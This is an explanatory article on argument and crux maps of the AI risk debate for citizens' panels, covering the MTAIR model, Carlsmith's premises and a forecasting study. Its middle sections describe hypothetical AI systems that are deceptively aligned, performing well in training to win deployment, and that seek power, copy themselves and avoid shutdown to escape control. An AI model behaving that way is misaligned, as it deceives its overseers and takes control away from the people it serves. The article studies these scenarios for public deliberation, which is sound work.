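# Argument maps and crux maps of the AI risk debate, and their use in public deliberation

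## Argument maps, cruxes and public deliberation

An argument map is a diagram whose links show which claims support or attack others. A crux map also marks the few disputed claims that account for most of a disagreement. Lawyers, teachers and planners drew such diagrams long before anyone drew one about artificial intelligence (AI). Since about 2019, researchers have also drawn them for the dispute over whether AI could cause a catastrophe, where qualified people's probability estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

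That spread is a practical problem for public deliberation, meaning organised discussion in which citizens, often chosen by lot, learn about an issue, weigh it and make recommendations. Suppose a panel advising a government on AI hears from two equally well-qualified computer scientists, one who calls the risk of human extinction from AI negligible and one who calls extinction likely. The members can't check the technical work themselves, and comparing the experts' credentials doesn't settle who is right. But they can try to find out whether the experts disagree about what AI systems do today, what they will do in twenty years, how they work, or how much risk is worth taking.

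### A map with six claims

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. The support can be conclusive or only make the conclusion more probable. On a map, the main conclusion sits at the top as the root claim, and everything else connects to it. Support links run from premises to the claims they back, and attack links run from objections to the claims they would undermine.

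Here is a small invented map of the panel's problem.

| Short name | Claim | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI is likely to cause human extinction. | Root claim |
| Capability | Developers will build AI systems that outperform people at almost every task. | Supports Extinction, together with Lost control and Lethality |
| Lost control | People will fail to keep such systems under control. | Supports Extinction, together with Capability and Lethality |
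| Lethality | Such systems, once out of control, would kill everyone. | Supports Extinction, together with Capability and Lost control |
| Jumps | Capability will rise in sudden jumps, so safeguards built for one system will fail on the next. | Supports Lost control; attacks Gradual |
| Gradual | Capability will rise slowly enough for engineers to correct each failure in time. | Attacks Lost control and Jumps |

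Capability, Lost control and Lethality form a single reason, because none of them supports Extinction without the other two. Textbooks call these linked premises, or co-premises. A speaker would probably leave out Lethality. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder point out in *Using computer-aided argument mapping to teach reasoning* that people very rarely state all their premises, since they assume that listeners share the background, and that the unstated ones often hide something false or misleading. Writing the missing premise in its own box at least lets someone object to it.

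Jumps and Gradual, the two claims at the bottom, attack each other, so nobody can consistently hold both. A reader who accepts Jumps has to drop Gradual, which restores the support for Lost control and, with Capability and Lethality in place, for Extinction. A reader who accepts Gradual has to drop Jumps and Lost control, and with them the map's only argument for Extinction, though Extinction could still be true for some other reason. Both positions are consistent, and the map gives no reason to choose between them. It does show that Jumps, Lost control and the case for Extinction are accepted or rejected together, while Capability and Lethality are accepted in both positions.

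The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung gave this sort of tie an exact form in 1995. In his framework, which *An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation* (2024) restates, there is only a set of arguments and a relation recording which ones attack which. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It is admissible if, in addition, it answers every attack from outside: whenever some argument attacks a member, a member attacks that argument back. An admissible set that nobody can enlarge without breaking these rules is a preferred extension, and there may be several. The five claims below the root have two:

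- Capability, Lethality, Jumps, Lost control
- Capability, Lethality, Gradual

A set can include Lost control only if it also includes Jumps, because nothing else on the map defends Lost control against Gradual. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, built by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks and adding only those they can defend. Here, the grounded extension contains Capability and Lethality. A panel might treat those two as common ground, but they are in the extension only because nobody has drawn an attack on them yet. A later version of the formalism adds preferences between arguments, which the reader must supply, so someone who finds Jumps more credible than Gradual can break the tie.

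The same thing happens on maps of real arguments. The web essay *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* maps the philosopher David Chalmers's analysis of the "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence. The most contested step is his amplification premise, roughly that AI somewhat smarter than people will go on to produce AI that is far smarter. When the premise and the objections are on an equal footing, the evaluation gives two verdicts. Chalmers's replies to the objections include the thesis that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligence. Adding his replies leaves one verdict, in favour of the premise. Adding one counter to that thesis, the "complexity brake" (the idea that intelligence gets harder to understand the further research goes), turns the single verdict against the premise. If Chalmers answers that his thesis in turn defeats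 the brake, there are two verdicts again. The evaluation changed each time because of which arguments the mapper had entered so far, although nobody had learned anything new about AI, so a panel shouldn't read a single verdict at the top of a map as a finding.

An argument map can show when someone's position is incoherent. *Coherent Positions and their Logico-argumentative Implications*, a chapter in a study of climate engineering that the German research ministry commissioned, suggests that checking positions for coherence may be the most important benefit of argument analysis for policy advice. Several coherent positions always remain, and the analysis can't be used to choose between them. But a position fails if its claims contradict each other or its holder ignores what follows from their own concessions. For example, an expert who grants Capability, Lost control and Lethality but still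 calls the risk of extinction negligible should explain why to the panel.

A more modest use of argument maps is to help readers judge each reason separately. Davies and his co-authors report that students who read a debate in prose tend to count mistakes and conclude that the side with the most outrageous ones must be wrong. On a map, readers can remove a bad reason without affecting the others, so they can still recognize a decisive point from an expert who also made several poor ones.

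### Where the diagrams came from

Richard Whately drew something like an argument map in an 1826 logic textbook. The method was first used professionally in law, where John Henry Wigmore published a system for charting trial evidence in 1913. Wigmore claimed only that a chart could show what the analyst believed and how the analyst had reached that belief. He wrote that "the scheme need not show us what our belief ought to be" (quoted in Buckingham Shum, *The Roots of Computer Supported Argument Visualization*).

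In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a scheme for everyday reasoning that people still use. In his example, the datum is that Harry was born in Bermuda and the claim is that Harry is a British subject. The warrant is the general rule that justifies moving from one to the other, in this case that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. The statutes provide backing for the warrant, "certainly" or "probably" qualifies the claim, and a rebuttal lists exceptions, such as both parents having been aliens. The warrant is important in the AI debate because opponents can agree on the datum and still disagree about whether it supports the claim. For example, one argument holds that people will find countermeasures to the dangers of AI because they found them for past technologies. Someone can accept the history and still doubt that it applies to a failure from which nobody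 recovers.

Horst Rittel, a design theorist who studied planning, called a problem "wicked" if the people involved can't agree on what it is, it has no clear stopping point, and its solutions are better or worse rather than right or wrong. He and Werner Kunz devised issue-based information systems for such problems around 1970. The notation has three main elements: an issue (a question), positions that answer it, and arguments for or against each position. Any of these can raise a new issue. These maps start from a question instead of a claim, which suits a panel choosing a policy. For example, the issue might be "What should the government require of AI developers?", and the positions might be a licence, a public register and no new rules.

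Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman's gIBIS software put Rittel's notation on screen in 1988 and let users fold part of a large map into a single node. In the 1990s Robert Horn produced wall-sized printed maps of the debate over whether computers can think, an early published map about AI. The Australian philosopher van Gelder wrote a series of programs for students, from Reason! in 1998 and Reason!Able in 2000 to Rationale in 2006. Few of the prototypes from research laboratories lasted. Buckingham Shum attributes their success or failure to skill in mapping, training, interface design, the kind of problem, and whether users had a reason to make the effort. A recurring obstacle is that mapping feels to beginners like learning a foreign language, and people slip back into ordinary talk.

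### Cruxes and the double crux

A full map of the AI risk debate would contain hundreds of claims, most of which wouldn't matter to any given person. The claims that do matter are that person's cruxes. If they changed their mind about a crux, they would also change their mind about the main question.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, built a conversation technique on this idea. Two people who disagree about a statement A look for a double crux. A second statement B is a double crux if they also disagree about B, the one who believes A would give it up if B proved false, and the one who rejects A would accept it if B proved true. In CFAR's example, A is "middle school students should wear uniforms", and B might be that uniforms reduce class distinctions by making it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes.

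The technique has five steps.

1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence will do, for example if one person puts a claim at 60% and the other at 90%.
2. Make it concrete. The two define their terms, pick specific test cases and where possible argue about actions or observable events. Some disagreements vanish here, which CFAR counts as a success.
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person first lists their own cruxes alone, so as not to anchor on the other's, and then they compare. They also say aloud what it would take to make them stop believing.
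4. Check that the crux is real. Each imagines B settled one way and then the other, and watches for a lingering "yes, but". If the belief in A wouldn't move, B was the wrong statement.
5. Repeat. B often needs a C beneath it, and C a D, until the two reach something they can look up or test.

In *Double Crux*, CFAR's handbook chapter on the technique, Sabien says the pair have succeeded when they accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about A. For example, they might agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and shouldn't if they don't. This is progress because the believer was at first committed only to "if not B, then not A", and the doubter only to "if B, then A". Once both accept both statements, their argument about A becomes an argument about B.

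Sabien wrote that the method had "yet to receive formal study", and the case for it rests on the experience of people who teach it. It also requires humility, good faith, curiosity, and a conviction that almost any well-defined question has a true answer. Two experts in front of an audience may lack good faith, since a speaker who wants to win has a reason to hide the real crux among many supporting points. Lay people may not know enough about the subject. A reader who commented on Sabien's chapter described a dispute with several practitioners of the method over something like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, when none of the group knew any medicine. They searched their own beliefs for a crux and never consulted a textbook. A citizens' panel on AI would therefore do better to look for the experts' cruxes before its own.

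People can argue fiercely about a claim that isn't a crux for any of them, because their conclusions don't depend on it. Suppose two experts on a panel disagree about whether chatbots "really understand" language. If chatbots do, the calm expert, who relies on Gradual, still expects engineers to fix each failure in time, and the alarmed expert still expects control to fail. If they don't, the calm expert has no new reason to worry, and the alarmed expert still worries, arguing that a system can do damage without understanding anything. The same question could be a crux for someone else, such as a sceptic who thinks AI will never be very capable without understanding. The test for a crux therefore has to be applied to each person separately.

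Most people hold these views by degrees, and so the test does too. Call the probability a person assigns to a claim their credence. The credence in extinction is then an average over the two ways Jumps could turn out:

P(extinction) = P(extinction | jumps) × P(jumps) + P(extinction | no jumps) × P(no jumps)

In an invented example, the alarmed expert puts the probability of jumps at 80%, and the probability of extinction at 40% if they happen and 5% if they don't, for an overall extinction risk of 33%. The calm expert puts jumps at 2%, and extinction at 30% if they happen and 0.1% if they don't, for an overall risk of about 0.7%. Whether jumps happen is a crux for both experts, since learning the answer would change both estimates a lot. "Really understands" is not a crux, because each expert's estimate of extinction risk is nearly the same whether it is true or false. The simple if-then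 version also hides an asymmetry. If jumps happen, the experts end up close together, at 40% and 30%. If they don't, both are less worried than before, but the alarmed expert's estimate is still fifty times the calm expert's, so the alarmed expert must have some further reason that isn't on the map.

### Five kinds of premise

Once a panel has identified a crux, how to deal with it depends on what sort of claim it is. In *Why They Disagree*, a study of podcast interviews about AI, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) sort premises into five types and suggest how people might deal with a disagreement over each. The examples below are not from the study.

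| Type | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Today's leading AI systems sometimes take actions that their developers have forbidden. | Data: test records and incident reports |
| Forecast | AI systems will outperform people at almost every task by 2040. | Waiting, and updating as evidence comes in |
| Causal | Training a system to obey in tests makes it obey outside them. | Experiment |
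| Definitional | A system is under control if its developers can switch it off. | Translation: each side restates its view in the other's terms |
| Evaluative | Faster medical progress is not worth a 1% chance of extinction. | Negotiation, or a vote |

Waiting to see which expert is right is a poor remedy when the forecast is extinction. A panel would have to ask the two experts for earlier signs, on which their predictions for the next couple of years differ. Evaluative premises raise a different problem, because a computer scientist has no more authority over them than a layperson does. The panel's own judgement should count for most on these premises, but an expert can introduce one without anybody noticing.

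A single box can also mix types of claim. In the small map above, "Capability will rise slowly enough for engineers to correct each failure in time" joins a forecast about speed to a causal claim about what engineers can do with the time. An expert might accept the slow rise but deny that anyone can correct the failures, and the map has no place for that view. Davies and his co-authors teach students to put one claim in each box, which avoids this problem. The real case that looks most like the panel's problem is Koçak and colleagues' comparison of Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks lasting control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both treated extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety work to keep pace, and also about whether anyone could recover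 from a failure.

### How a panel hears evidence

Citizens' assemblies and smaller citizens' juries vary in design but usually follow a similar sequence. Organisers draw members by lot, adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Specialists, often with representatives of interested groups, advise on the briefing papers and on which speakers to invite. In the learning phase, speakers give short talks and members question them, often after agreeing on questions in small groups with a facilitator. Members then discuss the options, draft recommendations and vote. Time is short throughout. A speaker may get fifteen minutes, and two speakers who disagree may never address the same claim.

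Organisers could introduce a map at the briefing stage. Alongside the usual summary of "both sides", members would get a page showing what the two experts both accept, where they disagree, and what type of claim they disagree about. The organisers would have to interview the experts beforehand and let each correct their own part.

A map could also change how members question the experts. Members tend to ask a worried expert why they are worried, and the expert repeats their talk. With a map, members can point to a box and ask, "If you turned out to be wrong about this one, what would your estimate be?" If the expert answers "about the same," the box isn't a crux for them, and the members can move on. They can put the same question to the other expert and compare the answers.

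In group work, each table of participants could sort the boxes by type, send factual gaps back to the speakers and keep the evaluative premises for its own discussion. The person drawing the map probably shouldn't be a member, because the notation feels foreign at first. In Conklin's Dialog Mapping, which uses Rittel's scheme of issues, positions and arguments, a trained facilitator draws the map on a shared screen while the group talks, and checks each entry with the people who made the point.

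## Diagrams of AI risk hypotheses built by researchers, 2019 to 2025

The invented map has six boxes, but researchers mapping the real dispute needed many more, and each project built on the one before. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram of the main disputed hypotheses in 2019. From 2021, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) expanded it into a software model meant to hold probabilities. In 2025, Valentin Meyer, a master's student, tried to have language models do the mapping. Both later projects also drew on a written argument by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, in which he put a probability on each of six premises.

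### The 2019 diagram

Cottier and Shah (2019) wrote *Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment* for people who already worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its overseer intends. Each of their fifteen hypotheses is a yes-or-no question in its own box. For example, "Discontinuity to AGI?" is much the same question as Jumps. It is about whether capability will suddenly shoot up on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match any person at almost every economically relevant mental task. Other boxes contain scenarios in which things go wrong and research approaches that might prevent them.

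Arrows labelled Yes, No and Defer lead out of the hypothesis boxes. Defer is for people who think a question is too confused to answer yet. An arrow means the answer is evidence for or against what it points to. Cottier and Shah describe the arrows as "flows of evidence or soft relations", and warn readers not to follow one without checking the reasoning beside it. A reader can answer Yes and still reject what the arrow points to without contradicting themselves, so the diagram, unlike Dung's frameworks, can't be used to work out which positions are coherent.

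These are some of the links between hypotheses and research approaches:

| Hypothesis | Question | A "yes" favours |
|---|---|---|
| Agentive AGI? | Will the first AGI behave like a single agent that pursues its goals without limit? | Guarantees of alignment that come close to proof |
| Inconspicuous failure? | Will a catastrophic failure be overwhelmingly hard to recognise or anticipate? | Guarantees of alignment that come close to proof |
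| Broad basin for corrigibility? | Will a system that tries to help its overseer tend to correct its own errors of alignment? | Trial and error, if no sudden jump in capability cuts it short |
| ML scales to AGI? | Can today's machine learning (ML) methods reach general human ability? | Safety research on today's systems |
| Deep insights needed? | Does building an aligned AI require a much deeper understanding of intelligence? | Foundational research |

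Cottier and Shah think "Agentive AGI?" is a strong crux. Someone who answers Yes tends to fear a superintelligence that resists correction. They expect only one chance to get it right, so they want something like a proof of safety. Someone who answers No may expect what Eric Drexler calls comprehensive AI services, a large collection of specialised systems with no long-term goals. They can plan to fix problems as they appear. Some people accept Drexler's picture but still worry, because agents may be more efficient, which would give developers a reason to build them too. This argument appears in a separate box, "Incentive for agentive AGI?", with the counterargument that developers might find agents too risky and settle for services.

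The diagram omits premises that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. An outsider might well reject that thesis, for instance because they think a truly intelligent system would see that killing everyone is wrong, and would find no box for their objection. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the diagram also omits deliberate misuse and the question of whether AI researchers will be cautious and competent by default. A panel deciding whether to regulate those researchers would want that question near the top of the diagram.

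Another commenter asked why an arrow ran from agentive AI to a scenario in which AI systems outcompete humans economically. The author who replied a few months later wasn't certain of the original reason but tried to reconstruct it. The commenter had also suggested a different arrow, but the author thought that connection was too weak to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". A missing arrow may therefore mean that two claims are unrelated, or only that the diagram had no room for the connection.

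### The MTAIR model

Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the MTAIR team, which Cottier also joined. Members divided up the subject, read the literature on their own parts, diagrammed them, and revised the diagrams after comments from outside researchers. They posted the map in instalments from August 2021 and asked readers which cruxes were missing and which claims weren't really in dispute.

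The team built the map in Analytica, a commercial modelling program. Most boxes on the top-level diagram are modules that open to show a smaller map. The input modules cover hardware, AI research, neuroscience, races between developers, and general analogies such as human evolution. They feed into modules on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the project's term for AI so advanced that it would probably transform society. Those modules cover how HLMI might arrive, how fast it would improve, and whether safety research would succeed. The last modules cover possible catastrophes.

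An arrow from A to B means that learning about A should change the probability of B, whether or not A causes B. A small square can show that several boxes combine by AND, OR or NOT. Once someone fills in the probabilities, the program can run a Monte Carlo calculation, which repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs and counts how often catastrophe follows.

One route through the map runs from a hypothesis about training to a catastrophe. The project's post *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* covers its first two steps, and *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* covers the rest.

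1. Training produces a mesa-optimiser. Training is a search for a system that scores well on some objective, and the search may turn up a system with a goal of its own. Natural selection optimised for reproduction and produced humans, who also pursue pleasure.
2. The mesa-optimiser is deceptively aligned. It does well in training only so that its developers will deploy it, after which it can pursue its own goal.
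3. The HLMI seeks influence over people and resources. Deceptive alignment makes this more likely but not certain, because a deceptive system might stop seeking influence after deployment.
4. The leading project tries for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to neutralise any opposition. It does so either because the HLMI seeks influence or because the people in charge direct it to.
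5. The project succeeds. For this, governments, laws and rival AI systems must fail to stop it. In addition, several HLMIs must form a coalition, or the first HLMI must win before it has rivals, or one HLMI must overtake the others.
6. The project is misaligned, either because the HLMI is or because the people running it are. The team counts a misaligned project with a decisive advantage as an existential catastrophe.

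In the final outcome, the project both gains a decisive advantage and is misaligned. Deceptive alignment makes both more likely, because a deceptive system is more likely to seek power and people are less likely to notice and correct its misbehaviour.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose deceptive alignment has a 50% chance of occurring. If it occurs, the project has a 60% chance of gaining the advantage and an 80% chance of being misaligned. If it doesn't, both chances are 20%. Assuming nothing else connects the two, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 26%. Someone working from a flat list of risks would see only the averages, 40% and 50%, and multiply them to get 20%.

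A separate module covers gradual loss of control, where no project gains a decisive advantage. It includes three possible outcomes. AI systems might slowly take civilisation off course by pursuing poor substitutes for what people want, misaligned systems might collectively take power, or AI might do what its users ask while competition between those users destroys most of what they value.

The team admitted that the logic of these modules was too binary. The modules also left out the possibility of recovering from a temporary loss of control. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed about that possibility, so the map doesn't cover part of their dispute. The module on whether HLMI would behave like a goal-maximising agent was still unfinished. Cottier and Shah had called a similar question a strong crux.

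The project produced a qualitative map. The team also wanted experts to supply probabilities, but explained in the final instalment that this was hard because researchers who mean different things by HLMI will give dates for its arrival that can't sensibly be averaged. The team therefore planned to start by asking experts to sort cards with terms on them into groups, then discussing their reasons. It had tried this internally but not yet with outside experts, and hadn't worked out how to summarise the results. The abstract of the June 2022 summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, describes an "initial software-based implementation" that can take in probability estimates, but mentions no estimates from experts.

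Experts will give numerical estimates for smaller diagrams. For *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI specialists and a few skilled forecasters to produce simplified networks of forecasting questions. MTAIR's software demonstration used an existing argument, Carlsmith's. Meyer reproduces the demonstration's diagram in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of his thesis. The diagram uses Carlsmith's premises as the "inside view", alongside more general prior estimates.

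### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems would escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. His estimate concerned APS systems, which are advanced (they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion), planning (they make and carry out plans) and strategically aware (they understand what gaining power would do for them).

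Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true, which is what allows him to multiply them.

| By 2070: | Carlsmith's 2021 figure | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
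| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in such ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Premises 3 and 5 lower the total most. On premise 3, Carlsmith thought developers might eliminate much power-seeking by training hard against every visible sign of it, and that ordinary testing would catch many failures before deployment. He also thought some developers would deploy doubtful systems anyway because of overconfidence or competition. On premise 5, he noted that $1 trillion in damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of disempowering everyone.

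Readers can put in their own figures. Someone who agrees with everything else but raises premise 3 from 40% to 80% gets a total of 10.3%, and someone who lowers it to 10% gets 1.3%. An expert who thinks the risk is one in ten thousand can reach that figure by rejecting a single premise. But an expert who thinks it is 50% has to raise several premises at once, or believe in a route to catastrophe that isn't in the table, because even complete certainty about premise 3 only brings the total to 12.8%. So a panel can ask the first expert which premise they reject, but it may need to go through the whole list with the second.

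The figures are one person's tentative estimates from 2021. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he put his overall estimate above 10%. Doubling the probability of either premise 3 or premise 5 would be enough to produce that change, and so would smaller increases in several premises, so a reader can't tell from the new total alone which premises he had revised.

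### Do long chains push the answer down?

Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make a conclusion look too unlikely, because people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the "multiple stage fallacy". Someone who never goes above 90% for a premise can't give a six-premise argument more than about 53%, or a twelve-premise argument more than about 28%, whatever the evidence.

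They may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems had already seized enough power to do a trillion dollars of damage, the world's safeguards would have failed badly, so premise 5 should look more likely than it does now. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

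Carlsmith raised all three problems himself. He accepted that his figure was a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe and said he would probably add a percentage point or two. In response to the other two problems, he argued that short arguments have the opposite fault, because someone who estimates the conclusion directly can forget how many things have to go wrong first. He also argued that some events do depend on many conditions.

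As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises instead of six, and estimated them at 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, so using fewer premises didn't raise the answer. This is weak evidence, because he made both sets of estimates and admitted he had got used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A better test would give each version to different people who had seen neither.

There is also more than one reasonable way to divide the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) covers a closely related argument with different claims, and its appendix matches them to Carlsmith's premises. One of its claims is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or deployment, which isn't a separate premise for Carlsmith. A panel can avoid much of this trouble by not asking anyone for the product of the probabilities.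 The premises are still useful as a list of questions if someone also asks each expert whether catastrophe could happen another way.

### Language models as mappers

In the thesis's *Preface*, Meyer calls MTAIR's style of modelling "arduously manual". Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes a prototype called AMTAIR that uses a language model to turn a text about AI risk into a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each box has a table of probabilities, one for every combination of its parents, the boxes with arrows into it. The probability of any complete outcome is the product of one entry from each table:

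P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Meyer's simple test case is a textbook network about wet grass. The chance of rain is 20%. The chance that the grass gets wet is 99% with both rain and the sprinkler, 80% with rain alone, 90% with the sprinkler alone and 1% with neither. If the sprinkler runs on 1% of rainy days and 40% of dry ones, the grass is wet about 45% of the time, and finding it wet raises the probability of rain from 20% to 35%. In a network about AI, a reader could enter a failed safety test in the same way and see how much the probability of catastrophe rises.

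AMTAIR works in two stages. First, the language model extracts the claims from a text and writes them in ArgDown, a plain-text notation that uses indentation to show which claims bear on which. A person can check this structure before probabilities are added. Then the program uses the structure to generate questions about how probable each claim is, given the claims that bear on it, and the language model looks for answers in the text. The output lists the same claims with their probabilities in a notation called BayesDown, and conventional software draws the network from it.

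The second stage requires probabilities that most texts don't contain. A box with three yes-or-no parents needs eight. Carlsmith gave one probability for each premise, assuming all the earlier ones hold, and said little about what happens when some of them fail. If a language model fills in the missing probabilities, the network will contain judgements that Carlsmith never made, and readers will have trouble telling them from his.

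Carlsmith's argument was the main complex test case. Meyer also compared automated extractions with ones made by hand. An appendix on validation has a section called "The Chimera of Ground Truth", followed by one on accepting legitimate variation, since two careful readers can draw different maps of the same text. An accuracy score for an extraction program therefore measures how closely its map matches the one made by particular people, not whether the text's author would recognise it.

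Errors can also occur before the program runs. Meyer's summary of Carlsmith in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, which he attributes to the MTAIR model, gives the six probabilities as 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%. Four of these are wrong, as Carlsmith's own were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. The wording and order of the premises also differ, and the first covers "this century" instead of the period to 2070. The figures in the summary multiply to 6.4%, but the total beside them is still 5%. Meyer doesn't present this list as the program's output, so these errors aren't evidence against the language model.

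### What an outsider could use

Meyer suggests that a policymaker who doesn't know the mathematics can still see on a diagram how the box for power-seeking connects to the box for human disempowerment. That is probably true of a small network, but on the MTAIR map the route from mesa-optimisers to catastrophe runs through several modules, and a reader has to open each one and learn terms such as "deceptive alignment" and "decisive strategic advantage". The team had planned its card-sorting exercise because specialists didn't agree on what such terms meant. A citizen who hears each speaker for fifteen minutes is much less likely to work them out. Meyer also lists "democratic exclusion" among the objections to the approach.

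The maps also go out of date. Cottier and Shah wrote in 2019 that support for the hypothesis of a sudden jump in capability, which was central to the early arguments for AI risk, had apparently fallen a lot within a few years. When the MTAIR team published its account of takeover scenarios, it was already referring readers to newer posts for a better one. Editing the full model required an expensive Analytica licence, because the free version could view large models but edit only small ones. An organiser who wanted to correct one box for a citizens' panel would have needed the paid software and someone who understood the module.

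Carlsmith's list is the easiest of these maps for lay people to use, even though it isn't a diagram. It fits on a page, and an organiser could put most of it into ordinary language, though premise 3 would need the most work. Each expert could give a probability for each of the six premises before the hearing, and members could compare the answers line by line. The larger maps would be more useful to the organisers, who could search them for disputed claims missing from the six premises, such as whether people could correct a misbehaving system after deployment. The organisers would still need other sources for questions about misuse and about how careful AI developers are likely to be.

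## The adversarial collaboration between AI sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the *Conditional Trees* interviews, organised an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, a study in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement. The institute was looking for events before the end of 2030 that could explain or narrow the disagreement. Eleven participants were sceptical that AI would cause a catastrophe this century and eleven were worried about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reports that eight weeks of argument changed neither side's forecasts much. The median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

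### Who took part

The study followed a tournament that the institute held in 2022. Specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with a record of accurate predictions) estimated the chances of various threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views. Critics suspected that the participants hadn't engaged with each other enough, or that nobody had made the case for AI risk well. In 2023 the organisers therefore gave a smaller group more time and more help.

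The organisers chose the sceptics from tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, explained their forecasts well and seemed collaborative. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. For the worried group, the organisers wanted people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI.

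The sceptics had extra reading on AI risk and three question sessions with outside experts. Everyone argued on an online forum and had a call every two weeks with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. On each call, the two people summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

The main question was whether AI would cause human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" by 2100. A collapse meant that, for at least a million years, either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. This is much narrower than Carlsmith's definition of existential catastrophe, so a panel shouldn't compare the two sets of figures directly. If AI systems took power permanently but left billions of people alive, Carlsmith would almost certainly call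 it an existential catastrophe, but it wouldn't count here. One worried participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55%, partly because they now gave more weight to AI taking over without wiping people out.

### Turning a crux into a question about 2030

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Most were too vague to forecast, so the organisers turned the promising ones into yes-or-no questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. Every two weeks they picked about 11 and asked for "flash" forecasts, which took ten minutes each. They ended up with 33 flash questions and four in-depth ones. Participants spent about an hour on the in-depth questions and wrote out their reasons.

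For example, both groups cared about whether AI could escape human control. The question became whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar project would conclude that leading AI models had three abilities: planning how to copy themselves, acquiring resources, and avoiding being switched off "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

Write C for a yes on the crux question and U for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Each participant gave P(U), P(C) and P(U | C), the probability of catastrophe if the crux question resolved yes. The organisers worked out the remaining probability from those three:

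P(U | no C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)]

If the result was negative, the three answers contradicted each other, and the organisers asked the participant to revise them. They dropped 13 of 647 sets of forecasts, six because the answers still contradicted each other and seven because the result was exactly 0% or 100%, which the organisers took to be a mistake.

A panel can't infer a policy's effect from these conditional probabilities. Someone who thinks regulation reduces the risk might still become more worried on learning that the United States had regulated AI, because politicians may have acted only after something alarming happened. Most participants seem to have answered this way, by imagining what else would probably be true if C had happened.

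### Scoring a crux

The organisers scored each question in two ways. Value of information (VOI) is how far one person expects the answer to move their own estimate. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how far the answer should shrink the disagreement between two people. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

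VOI is the average of two such distances, one for each answer, weighted by how likely the person thinks that answer is:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(no C) × KL(P(U | no C), P(U))

With base-10 logarithms, the formula reproduces the published figures. The organisers chose a logarithmic score because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The formula only partly reflects that view, since it still gives the change from 15% to 18% a score almost nine times as high.

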